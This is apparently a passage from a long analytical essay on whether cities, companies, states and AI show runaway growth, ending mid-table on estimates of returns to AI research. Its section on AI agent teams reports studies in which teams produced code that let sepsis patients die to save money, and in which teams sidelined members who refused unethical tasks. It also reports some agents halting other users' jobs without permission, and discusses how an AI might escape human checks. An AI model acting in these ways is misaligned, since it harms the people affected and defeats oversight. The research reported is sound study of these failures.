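China differs slightly in that larger companies there borrow proportionally more, with an exponent of 1.09. If that went on indefinitely, a company would reach a size at which every extra yuan of assets was borrowed, and the equation would then give infinitely fast growth. Lenders would presumably stop lending before that point.

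Zhang and colleagues found no sign of a maximum company size. A mammal stops growing because the energy it needs for upkeep rises faster than its energy supply, whereas companies keep growing, but at a declining percentage rate. Some, including Apple, have grown well above the average curve. Zhang and colleagues left companies that were losing money out of their main analysis, though they say that short-term losses make little difference to the exponents. More importantly, the curve describes companies only while they survive, and most don't survive long.

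### The half-life of a public company

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They measured a company's lifespan from its first reported sales to its last. About half of any group of companies stopped reporting sales within a decade. Estimates of this half-life ranged from 7 to 12 years, and the lowest came from a method that ignored companies still reporting sales at the end of the study period.

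A company's chance of disappearing in a given year hardly depended on its age. One that had been listed for thirty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for ten. Some earlier researchers had argued that young companies are the most fragile, and others that old companies become rigid and fail. The data only weakly supported a third idea, that companies are safe for a few years after going public while they rely on the money they raised.

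Companies that die in this sense have usually not failed. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 per cent of exits, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8 per cent. Most of the rest left the stock market or were classed as "other". A bought company no longer grows independently, but its factories and staff often carry on inside the buyer.

The paper notes that its result seems to conflict with the existence of very old companies, calculating that of 100 million companies, 4,500 would survive a century and none would survive two. But that calculation uses a death rate of 10 per cent a year, which implies a half-life of only seven years. With the paper's preferred half-life of ten years, about 100,000 would survive a century and about 95 would survive two, so the conflict is much smaller. Some conflict remains, because the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi lasted from AD 578 to 2006,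 which no constant death rate of this size would allow. Listed companies also don't represent all businesses. *On the Mortality of Companies* found that start-ups founded from 1947 to 1954 died off faster than those founded since 1994.

### Why one firm does not do everything

Economists had asked long before why firms stop growing. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why firms exist at all, when people could trade with one another instead. He answered that using a market has costs, because buyers have to find sellers, agree prices and write contracts. A firm saves these transaction costs by having managers instruct employees.

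Coase then asked why, in that case, a single big firm does not produce everything. He argued that organising work inside a firm also has costs, which rise as the firm grows and its managers make more mistakes about where to put people and equipment. The firm expands until one more task would cost as much to organise inside as to buy outside.

Oliver Williamson explained more exactly what goes wrong inside large firms. Each layer of managers loses or distorts some of the orders passing down and the information passing up. If 90 per cent of what top managers intend gets through each layer, a firm with three layers carries out 73 per cent of its plans and a firm with six carries out 53 per cent.

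Williamson also argued that firms can't get round this by merging, because head office can't credibly promise to interfere only when it helps. If it could keep such a promise, a merged firm would never do worse than the two separate ones, and repeated mergers could bring the whole economy into one firm. Managers in a merged firm no longer keep the profits of their own division, so they have less reason to work hard and more reason to lobby their superiors.

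These limits can change. Coase noted that inventions such as the telephone make it cheaper to manage people at a distance, which favours larger firms, although the same inventions may also make markets cheaper to use.

American business has become much more concentrated. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann found that the largest 1 per cent of corporations held about 70 per cent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97 per cent in the 2010s. In late 2025, the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of big American companies, made up about 40 per cent of its value, roughly double the top ten's share a decade earlier.

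Concentration can rise even if large companies grow more slowly, because the top 1 per cent consists of tens of thousands of companies and its membership keeps changing. Mergers also put the same assets into fewer hands without anyone's growth accelerating. The stock market figure is more striking because it concerns so few companies, though it partly reflects what investors expect them to earn later. Concentration is decent evidence that the practical limits on firm size have loosened, but weak evidence that any firm is heading for control of everything, because a rising share of a national market is compatible with dozens of rivals.

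### Fewer and larger states

The long record of states looks more like convergence on one endpoint. In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had about half a million independent political units around 1500 BC, most of them single villages. By 2005, there were 193.

He thought war had caused most of this, but only where the losers couldn't leave. In the Amazon forest, a defeated village could move and plant its crops elsewhere. In the narrow river valleys of coastal Peru, with desert on both sides, it had to stay and submit. Villages there merged into chiefdoms and chiefdoms into states. But the mergers were fragile. In what is now Georgia, the paramount chief of Coosa left conquered chiefs in charge of their own people, and one of them stopped paying tribute. Powhatan, in Virginia, replaced conquered chiefs with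 his brothers and sons.

A plain count of states gives Russia and Monaco equal weight. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, the political scientist Rein Taagepera (1997) therefore used an effective number of states, which gives large states more weight. It is 1 divided by the sum of the states' squared shares of land. If one state has half the land and two others have a quarter each, the effective number is about 2.7.

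The effective number of polities (independent political units), measured by area, fell from perhaps a million before 3000 BC to 24 in 1995. Much of the fall came in sudden drops. The first came when Egypt united around 3000 BC. The second came after 600 BC, when Persia and then China learned to govern through provincial officials without letting them become independent princes. A third drop after 1600, which Taagepera regards as less certain, came with better navigation and later the telegraph.

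Taagepera fitted an exponential curve to the whole record, and it reaches a single state around the year 3800. The same method applied to population gives about 4300. Taagepera and Nemčok's 2024 update, *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, revises these dates to about 3700 and 5000, with a combined estimate of 4600. Taagepera reports that in 1978 Carneiro projected a date of about 2300. In 2005 Carneiro called the trend irresistible but said that a world state, if it came, would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years.

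These dates deserve very little confidence. An exponential decline will eventually reach 1 whatever the data are, so choosing that curve assumes an eventual world state. The figures also differ from the line by up to a factor of ten. Measured by population, the effective number has shown no trend since about AD 100, when it was around 5; in 1995 it was 15.

Taagepera himself gives another reason for doubt. Empires often broke size records by claiming desert, steppe and tundra where hardly anyone lived. All such land except Antarctica now belongs to somebody, so a state can set the next record only by taking land from another state. He and Nemčok both stress that projections are not predictions.

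### The twentieth century went the other way

The number of states has risen sharply since 1945. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193. Our World in Data's *A century ago, around half of today's independent countries were European colonies* reports that 97 of today's countries were colonies in 1925, and most decolonisation happened around the 1960s. In *The Long Run Trend in Sovereign State Proliferation*, Papanikos (2026) counts 36 sovereign states in 1820 and 195 in 2020. The 1820 figure must leave out many African and Asian kingdoms, so the true number probably fell before it rose.

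Taagepera's effective number of states is useful here because new states are often small. Measured by area, it fell to its lowest ever, 9, in 1925, when the British empire was at its largest. It rose to 19 by 1990 and to 24 after the Soviet Union broke up. He thinks it won't rise much further, because it would stay below 30 even if Russia, Canada, India and China all lost their most restless regions.

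An earlier forecaster, Raoul Naroll, gave a world state an even chance of forming by 2200. He assumed there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union, and saw no reason to expect the Soviet Union to break up.

Large states don't seem to have become more durable, either. The typical large polity has stayed above half its maximum size for about 130 years, and that figure has not changed over 5,000 years. Those that expanded fastest tended to shrink soonest. If size helped a state hold on to what it had, these periods should have lengthened as states got bigger.

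### Similar societies, and why they decline

Societies could also converge by coming to resemble one another, without merging. *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) tested this with Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence. The study covered 414 societies from 30 places over the past 10,000 years, and grouped 51 variables into nine characteristics, such as population, levels of hierarchy, government, writing and money.

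All nine measures largely rose and fell together. A single score, calculated to capture as much of the variation as possible, accounted for 77 per cent of it. Someone who knows a society's population, territory and government can therefore make a fair guess at its writing and coins. The researchers checked this by predicting each part of the world from the rest. The predictions worked very well for North America and poorly for Southeast Asia, where there were only eight societies to predict.

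This is evidence of convergence, since societies in the Americas developed their institutions separately from those of Eurasia. But three of the nine characteristics are direct measures of size, and some of the other similarities come from neighbours copying each other. The data also end by 1900, so they miss most of the industrial age. In *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman (2020) reanalysed 271 of the societies and found two broad types, which suggests that societies may tend to move towards more than one endpoint.

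In many places the score stayed the same for centuries and then changed quickly. It fell at some point in most places, sometimes dramatically. Societies often kept part of what they had built, as Italy kept writing and coins after Rome fell. This may help to explain why complexity tends to recover.

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter offered a general explanation of the declines. He argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, rules and specialists, all of which take resources to maintain. The returns diminish, as they do in research, until extra complexity is no longer worth the resources it takes, and a shock that the society would once have survived brings it down.

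Rome is his best-known case. Early conquests paid for themselves in plunder. Once the empire had conquered its rich neighbours, it had to defend long borders out of ordinary taxes, so emperors reduced the silver in the coins and taxed farmers so heavily that some abandoned their land.

Tainter's account fits Rome well, but it is hard to test more widely, because historians can count officials far more easily than they can measure what the officials achieved. He allowed that a new source of energy can restart growth, as coal and oil did. In this respect his theory resembles the one about cities, in which innovations rescue a city from collapse. But Tainter's societies slow down as they approach the crisis, whereas the cities in the equation speed up.

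### What stopped each of them

Among cities, companies and states, only cities show signs of increasing returns to size, and the measured exponents may depend on where researchers draw city boundaries. The best available evidence indicates that companies have decreasing returns. Nobody has measured a comparable exponent for states, but the lifespan of empires has not changed, which is evidence against any lasting advantage from size.

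The obstacles differ as well. Cities run into expensive housing, limited resources and a limited supply of newcomers. Companies earn less on each extra dollar they invest, and very often another company then buys them. Empires have lost land to rivals and to subject peoples who wanted to govern themselves, a motive with no close equivalent in the theory of the firm. An obstacle that stopped one type of organisation may be absent for another, so the slowing of all three is only modest evidence that something else would slow down.

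None of them is clearly heading for a single endpoint. States come closest, because over thousands of years they have become fewer and more alike, but the fitted decline in their number proceeds at a constant percentage rate and halves it about every 365 years. That would be convergence without acceleration or runaway. (The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues for a world state on different grounds.)

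Limits on the growth of individual organisations need not limit the growth of the system they belong to, as Zhang and colleagues point out for companies. Each company grows more slowly than exponentially, yet the stock market as a whole grows exponentially, probably because new companies keep replacing old ones. The same could be true of economies and research communities. The rival tradition could therefore still be right that modern society as a whole underwent runaway growth, even though no empire or trading company ever did.

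## Corporations and states compared with AI as optimising systems

Writers compare organisations with AI for three purposes. Some argue that the rise of modern states, markets and companies was a singularity. Others treat the corporation as a warning about what happens when a powerful system pursues the wrong goal. And some argue that organisations already make themselves more intelligent, so the feedback loop in Good's argument is not new. These claims rest on different facts about companies and states, so each needs its own evidence.

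### The industrial revolution as a singularity

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argues in a blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, that the singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. He introduces the idea as a "semi-crank pet notion". In his account, each change that futurists expect already happened in the nineteenth century. Technology grew exponentially, yet so unpredictably that even geniuses could not forecast it far ahead. Society and the natural world changed profoundly, and old limits of distance and time disappeared. People also created vast, expanding systems that process information and control human beings, namely the market system and modern bureaucracies. He says these systems have a "drive" to expand but avoids the word "purpose", because they aren't intelligent in the way that people experience intelligence.

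Two of the three common meanings of "singularity" fit this period fairly well. Change accelerated, and nobody in 1750 could have predicted the world of 1918. The third meaning, an intelligence explosion, doesn't fit, because human brains stayed the same. An end date of 1918 is also hard to reconcile with the growth records, since world population growth didn't peak until 1963 and the world economy has grown faster since 1918 than before. If there was a singularity, 1918 is at most the date by which its main institutions were in place.

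In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman explains what he thinks was new about states and corporations. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* (1651) described the state as an "artificial man" that people build for their own protection, as a watchmaker builds a watch. Runciman concludes that this doesn't make the state an AI. Hobbes never said that the state could think, and he believed that groups tend to be more stupid than their members. The state's advantage is that it can act on a scale no individual can match, and it keeps working even when a fool is in charge. Runciman calls this superagency, as opposed to superintelligence.

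Runciman argues that modern states and corporations differ from earlier ones, even powerful ones like ancient Rome, because people can copy them. The same design works in Denmark and South Korea, which have little else in common, whereas pre-modern institutions were very hard to reproduce elsewhere. As the copies spread, economic growth took off after millennia of near stagnation, and life expectancy more than doubled. He calls this the First Singularity. If AI brings a second one, it will happen in a world that states and corporations still dominate.

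Runciman's argument gives some support to convergence, because a blueprint that works almost anywhere would help to explain why societies have come to resemble one another. But he also sees China, the United States, the European Union and India already taking different paths with AI, so a shared form of organisation still allows many different outcomes.

His causal claim is harder to assess. He says only that states and corporations "facilitated" the growth, and he mentions the scientific revolution, capitalism and luck among the rival explanations. In Britain, families and partnerships owned most of the early cotton mills. Parliament did not let people form a company by simple registration until 1844, more than half a century after the first steam-powered mills. The business corporation may therefore have been as much a result of the transformation as a cause. The state is more likely to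 have been a cause, because it existed before the transformation began.

### Companies as a warning about goals

In *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* (2013), the writer Tim Maly combines the historical claim with a warning. He begins with a thought experiment about an AI whose makers press a button whenever it answers correctly. The AI is built to maximise button presses, so once it is powerful enough it kills everyone and installs something that presses the button faster. Maly thinks our economy of profit-maximising firms is already a system like this. In his account, the easiest way to make a profit was for a long time to sell people better products, so the pursuit of profit also served human welfare. Then firms became powerful enough to reshape the world to suit themselves. Maly says he put these thoughts together quickly and that they need "about a million caveats",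 particularly about colonialism and racism.

In a 2017 talk quoted in *Must-Read* (DeLong, 2018), the science-fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844. He saw little sign that self-directed AI was coming soon, a forecast that has held up poorly, and proposed the history of the company as a better guide to the future than the singularity. Ted Chiang, also a science-fiction writer, made a similar argument that year in an essay for BuzzFeed News. He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields, and replied that technology start-ups already try to grow at any cost and destroy all competitors. He thought the imagined AI and the real companies both lacked insight, meaning the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing.

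In a discussion after a 2019 talk by the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis, the political scientist Robert Axelrod described how a company's behaviour changes with size. A small restaurant tries to make money and survive, while a huge chain also tries to control its surroundings, including the regulations it works under. Suppose a change in the law would let restaurants charge 1 per cent more, and campaigning for it costs $5 million. The change is worth $10,000 a year to a restaurant with sales of $1 million and $100 million a year to a chain with sales of $10 billion. Only the chain has a reason to lobby, even though both owners may want profit equally. A goal that is fairly harmless in a weak system can therefore become harmful as the system grows stronger, which is also the main worry about AI.

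In his talk *Emergences*, Hillis (2019) argues that corporations and nation states have developed goals of their own, which don't match those of their founders, owners, employees or customers. Employees could once ignore a stupid or unkind company policy, but now the policy is often built into software they can't override. Hillis also describes a feedback loop in which corporations invest their resources in AI and other technology, which makes them better at gathering resources. He thinks we may already be in a runaway situation.

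Hillis argues that no individual can control such a system. He bases this on a principle from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, which he states as the rule that a controller needs as many possible states as the thing it controls. In that form, the rule would exclude forms of control that already exist. A thermostat controls the temperature of a house without matching the complexity of everything inside, and a court can close down a company without understanding its software. One person can't control everything a large organisation does, but may still be able to control a few outcomes that matter.

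The psychologist Alison Gopnik replied to Hillis that, on average, people became much better at achieving their own goals after these superhuman systems appeared, and that they were healthier and had fewer accidents. She saw no reason in principle why a corporation's goals must conflict with human ones. Hillis answered that this depended on the balance of power, which technology might be tipping towards corporations. Gopnik's examples are good evidence against the claim that powerful artificial systems always harm people, but they are less reassuring about the future, because those gains came while voters, workers and customers could still push back.

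### Organisations that improve themselves

Before writing his paper against Bostrom about the limits of prediction, Sebastian Benthall applied the usual case for worrying about AI to organisations in a LessWrong post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* (Benthall, 2012). He counts both people and computers as parts of an organisation. Organisations have something like preferences, and economists routinely model them that way. They are far better than individuals at achieving many of their goals. They also try to become more intelligent by hiring analysts, buying computing power and paying for AI research. He concludes that if a superhuman intelligence that enhances itself is dangerous unless it is friendly, we should be worried about any organisation that is "mean".

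Benthall had put the idea to Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI. Muehlhauser gave two reasons for not counting organisations as superhuman intelligences. First, such an intelligence would be at least as good as people at almost every skill, and no organisation is best at music, stock trading, theorem proving and novel writing at once. Second, an organisation thinks with human brains, which must fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

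Benthall answered that only the skills relevant to an entity's goals should count, so an oil company doesn't need to write music. But by that standard a chess program is broadly intelligent too, since it has every skill its goal requires. He argued more convincingly that many organisations can calculate more than human brains alone could, because they already own or rent warehouses full of computers. Versatility also matters less than Muehlhauser suggested if, as Chalmers argued, a feedback loop needs only the skill of improving the system.

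Benthall did not establish how strong the loop is. A commenter replied that organisations "suffer from severe diminishing returns", and later data support this by showing that public companies' profits rise more slowly than their assets. Another commenter answered, "Yet they rule the world anyway." Both are right, because a loop can have diminishing returns and still produce something very powerful.

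The commenters also disagreed about whether any system with many parts must become inefficient as it grows. One pointed to search engines and large databases, where the communication each machine needs can grow only with the logarithm of the number of machines. Going from a thousand machines to a million then doubles the overhead per machine. This works when the job divides into pieces that machines can handle separately, and nobody in the discussion could show how much of thinking divides that way.

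### AI models as social technologies

All these writers treat AI as an agent and then ask whether organisations resemble it. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans instead argued in a 2025 article in *Science* that large AI models are best understood as cultural and social technologies, like writing, markets and bureaucracies, rather than as intelligent agents. A market price summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know, and an official form reduces a complicated life to a few categories. A language model similarly condenses what people have written into a form others can use.

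In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, DeLong adds professions, corporations and ideologies to the list of what he calls "slow-AI" systems. He argues that these systems make large societies possible but can also crush the people caught up in them. He thinks the important difference now is pace, because the new systems are fast and potentially autonomous.

If the social-technology view is right, we should ask about AI what historians ask about printing, such as who gains power and which institutions have to change. There would be little reason to expect runaway growth, because people would still have to supply the new knowledge. The view describes a question-answering chatbot better than it describes an agent that writes software, runs it and acts on the results. Unlike markets, AI systems can increasingly run experiments to find out how to improve their own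 kind of system. If they do this well, the comparison with printing leaves out AI's ability to improve AI, which matters most for the singularity hypothesis.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Yudkowsky has given the most detailed reply to the claim that corporations are already superintelligences. He asks which abilities they have and finds that they far exceed an individual in some and are no better in others.

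**Parallel work.** Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because the work divides into thousands of parts and different people can design the wing and the landing gear at the same time. Choosing a move in a board game doesn't divide up this way. Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. It could let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would not play much better than that person, so it would lose to the world champion. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against "the World", in which tens of thousands of people voted on each move.

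Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence in his 2014 book. A speed superintelligence thinks like a person but much faster, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence thinks better. AISafety.info, an introductory website, says that corporations come closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any existing group of people. It suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. Nobody can test this, but the chess game supports the idea. The World played far better than most of its voters could have done alone, partly because strong young players advised them, but it still lost to one exceptional person.

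**Serial speed.** Adding staff does not speed up a decision when each step depends on the one before. If a decision takes 20 steps and each takes a day of someone's thought, it takes 20 days however many people the company employs. A machine that thought a hundred times as fast would need less than five hours. This may be the most important difference for the singularity hypothesis, because each cycle of a feedback loop can't get much shorter if people have to do the thinking.

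A company that needs a second expert has to find and train one, while the owner of an AI system can start another copy whenever there is enough computing power to run it. The modern institutions Runciman describes can be copied only as blueprints, and each new state or company has to recruit people who may not follow the plan. Yudkowsky expects an advanced AI's copies to cooperate perfectly, but this is an assumption, and recent experiments with groups of AI agents cast some doubt on it.

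**Coherence of goals.** Yudkowsky compares the corporation with an imagined AI that wants only to make paperclips and would turn everyone into paperclips to get more. He says tobacco companies have behaved terribly, but their employees would refuse to do that. Managers are also sometimes lazy or afraid of prison. A company might gain from having a rival's chief executive murdered, but the people who took the risk would get only part of the benefit. So a corporation rarely pursues its interests as far as it could, and outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one it follows.

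This comparison is between real companies and a hypothetical machine. An AI's goals might be as muddled as a company's, which would shrink the difference. The example does show that human employees restrain a company, and that a company could lose that restraint by replacing them.

A company can change its rules but can't redesign the brains of its staff. Yudkowsky adds that companies show little interest in thinking better. Very few, for example, have set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on whether a project will succeed, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. An AI that could improve its own algorithms would gain much more for its effort. Benthall's point about warehouses weakens this contrast, since a company can hand more of its thinking to software and then improve the software. But the more a company does this, the more its growth depends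 on AI, and the less we can learn from that growth about organisations made up of people.

Competitors of similar size, larger alliances, governments and the public constrain every corporation, and the people in them think as fast as its own managers. Yudkowsky argues that an AI could escape such checks if it improved quickly enough. If it did everything a hundred times as fast as people, a two-month lead would give it time for nearly 17 years of human work. This argument assumes the rapid improvement that the singularity hypothesis predicts, so it can't also be evidence for the hypothesis.

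### When the members are AI agents

Most of these differences arise because organisations employ people. Companies can now assemble teams of AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and carry out tasks on their own. Researchers can therefore test which organisational problems disappear when AI agents replace the people.

Anthropic's research article on groups of its own models, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), reports that agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They do worse as long-lived equals with different goals and nobody in charge. Coase would have expected roughly this, since organising people is also expensive under those conditions.

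*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour. Ten were consulting proposals based on conduct that American regulators had punished, and two were software projects. On average, teams did better than single agents at the business goal and worse on ethics. Single agents refused more of the tasks, but this explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap for Claude Opus 4.1, the study's main model. When some members of a consulting team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

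Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why this happens. In their main experiments, a project manager divided a software task among eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The coders could not message one another. They compared each team with a single agent doing the whole task, and repeated most set-ups about 30 times for each of five models.

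In one task the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, while missing a case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving money and saving lives. The test had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Reaching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 of them, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445.

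Teams chose money more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught a share of the sepsis cases that was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models, but only 5 and 1 for the two weakest. The gap did not widen with capability in the second task, where the agents built a program to recommend news articles and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

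Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Each coder kept to its own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole system on real data, and so less likely to discover that it would let patients die. When an agent in a team did discover this, it was less likely to try to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams. After the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the system, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points. In the news task, these behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

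Such a calculation can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, but the researchers also tested changes to how the teams worked. Group chats and having agents review one another's code did not reliably help. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, often helped. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with written safety requirements for the system. A similar arrangement, with an independent ethics lead, also worked on the consulting tasks.

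All the agents were Claude models, and a Claude model judged their actions. The study also treats the single agent's choice as the right one. That seems reasonable when the alternative is letting patients die, but in other tasks a team might be right to accept more risk for a better result.

In those experiments, everyone on the team wanted the same thing. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people and have to share something, an arrangement closer to a market or a town than to a company. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each scenario, they compared one coordinator acting for all the users with a team of separate agents, one per user, that could message each other. The table gives the results for two Claude models in three of the settings.

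| What the users share | Measure of success | Opus 5: coordinator, team | Sonnet 5: coordinator, team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for overnight computing jobs | Value of finished work, as share of the best possible | 64%, 30% | 32%, 12% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, as share of the best possible | 92%, 81% | 93%, 78% |
| A fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84%, 71% | 74%, 65% |

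In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

The causes differed by task. In the computing task, agents had to decide whose jobs mattered most, and many did nothing. When teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent to 10. The OpenAI and Alibaba models acted more readily, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. In the group orders, the user's request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it.

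The remedies also varied by task. Adding a team leader with instructions to put the most valuable work first raised the computing teams above the coordinator, except in the largest groups. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84. For group orders, letting only a leader check out made no difference. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages made 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs succeed, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers reran them without the block.

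The coordinator had an important advantage because it received every request directly. No human manager can read everything that a thousand employees know, which is one reason companies need departments and reports. An AI with a large enough memory might avoid some of the overhead of organisation by using one mind where a company would use many. The experiments support this only for jobs small enough for one agent. Large teams can be useful for bigger tasks. Paliskara and colleagues mention that OpenAI used many agents working together to obtain its 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

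Whether adding agents helps seems to depend on the task, as it does when people design aircraft at Boeing or play chess. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, found that the performance of AI teams follows laws already known for networks of computers, and that the structure of the task limits it. Lin (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six ways of organising agents with a single agent on ten sets of reasoning, coding and tool-use problems. At most one of the six did better on average, though the tests used GPT-4.1, which was already an old model.

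Identical copies can even be a disadvantage, because copies that want the same thing may still need some way to behave differently. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take and warned them that others might follow it. The agents reasoned alike and crowded onto the same road, so the average journey rose from 64 minutes to 95, although any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. Giving each agent a different number in its instructions raised the average number of jobs completed by one OpenAI model from 6 to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1.

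These results count against the idea that AI copies automatically cooperate perfectly, and show that good behaviour in an individual model doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes this as a general problem. The worry that firms run by such agents could gradually push people out of the economy is a separate argument. But the failures are unlikely to last as long as those of human organisations. Srinivasan and colleagues could change a team's structure by editing a file and then run the new version 30 times, whereas a company that appoints a new safety director may wait years to learn whether it helped, and cannot rerun those years without the appointment.

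Fast experiments of this kind could let organisations improve themselves in a way that the organisations Benthall considered in 2012 could not. They still take a lot of time and computation. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that testing every arrangement once on the 74 scenarios they plan to release would take about 370 hours if the tests ran one after another, and would process 5.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Finding a better way to organise a fixed set of agents may also bring only a one-off gain, unless the better team produces better agents.

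### What an analogy can establish

An analogy is most useful for showing that something is possible, because a single example is enough. Companies and states show that people can build artificial systems that do things no individual could, spread across the world, and sometimes act against the interests of the people who depend on them. The industrial revolution likewise shows that human life can be transformed within a few generations.

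The analogy with companies can help predict what AI will do only if the feature they share causes the outcome. If large companies lobby because a small change in the law is worth a great deal to them, a powerful AI with a similar stake might do the same. If companies grow more slowly as they get bigger because managers can't keep track of everything, their record is weak evidence of how a system that can read every message would grow. Nobody has measured how much of the slowdown comes from human limits and how much comes from shrinking markets or a lack of good investments, which would also affect an AI company.

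The analogy with corporations and states can't settle whether AI growth would run away, because it gives no value for the growth exponent or the generation time. AI's differences in speed, copying and self-redesign directly affect both. The analogy also doesn't show how AI's growth would end. Even if the industrial revolution was a singularity, it left behind about two hundred states and millions of companies.

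Yudkowsky objects to using the comparison to dismiss the danger of AI or to change the subject. People have survived corporations, but human employees and equal rivals held those corporations back, so this is weak evidence that people would survive a system without such restraints. Saying that corporations are the real danger doesn't help either, unless one has first shown that AI is harmless or far away. His objection is sound, but corporations and AI have become harder to discuss separately, because the organisations building the most capable AI are corporations. They have investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, and they increasingly rely on AI to do the building.

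## Estimates of returns to research effort in AI

If machines took over AI research, whether progress sped up or slowed down would depend largely on the returns ratio, r, the number of times technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Economists estimate r from periods when people did the research. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort.

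Productivity in the United States grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year. Dividing the first by the second gives the returns to research effort, r, as 0.27, so research effort had to double almost four times for productivity to double once. AI research with returns that low would gradually slow down, since a runaway needs an r above 1.

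### Ideas in other industries

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) collected these figures, along with others for particular industries, products and firms. In every case they examined, research effort was rising steeply while each researcher achieved less. They conclude that growth stayed exponential because large increases in effort made up for the falling productivity of research. Their own estimate of r for the whole economy, from a slightly different method, is about 0.32.

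Ideas can get harder to find even when r is well above 1, so the title is easy to misread. Computer chips, for example, have an r of about 5 on Jones's figures, even though the research needed to double their density has risen eighteenfold.

The estimate for the whole economy is also weaker than it looks. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the data and got an r of about 0.25, but only by assuming that research effort affects productivity at all. Research effort and productivity rose so nearly in step that 67 years of data were about as informative as three for separating the effect of effort from that of rising difficulty. The researchers could not rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no influence on productivity.

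### Chess engines and other software

Software is a closer comparison with AI, and the best-documented example is Stockfish, a free chess program. Its efficiency, measured by the computing power it needed for a given standard of play, grew by 55 per cent a year between 2013 and 2024. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran, which grew by 23 per cent a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but they got 0.83 when they fitted the full growth model to the data.

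The simple division method credits all of Stockfish's improvement to the growth in testing, but Stockfish would have kept improving for a while even if the number of tests had stayed the same. This error matters because an r of 2.4 would produce runaway growth in an AI system, while an r of 0.83 would not. Even the careful estimate has a margin of error that includes 1.

The data for four other kinds of software included only an average rate of improvement, so the estimates combine that rate with broad assumptions about which values were plausible. Effort was measured by the number of people who published papers in each field.

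| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
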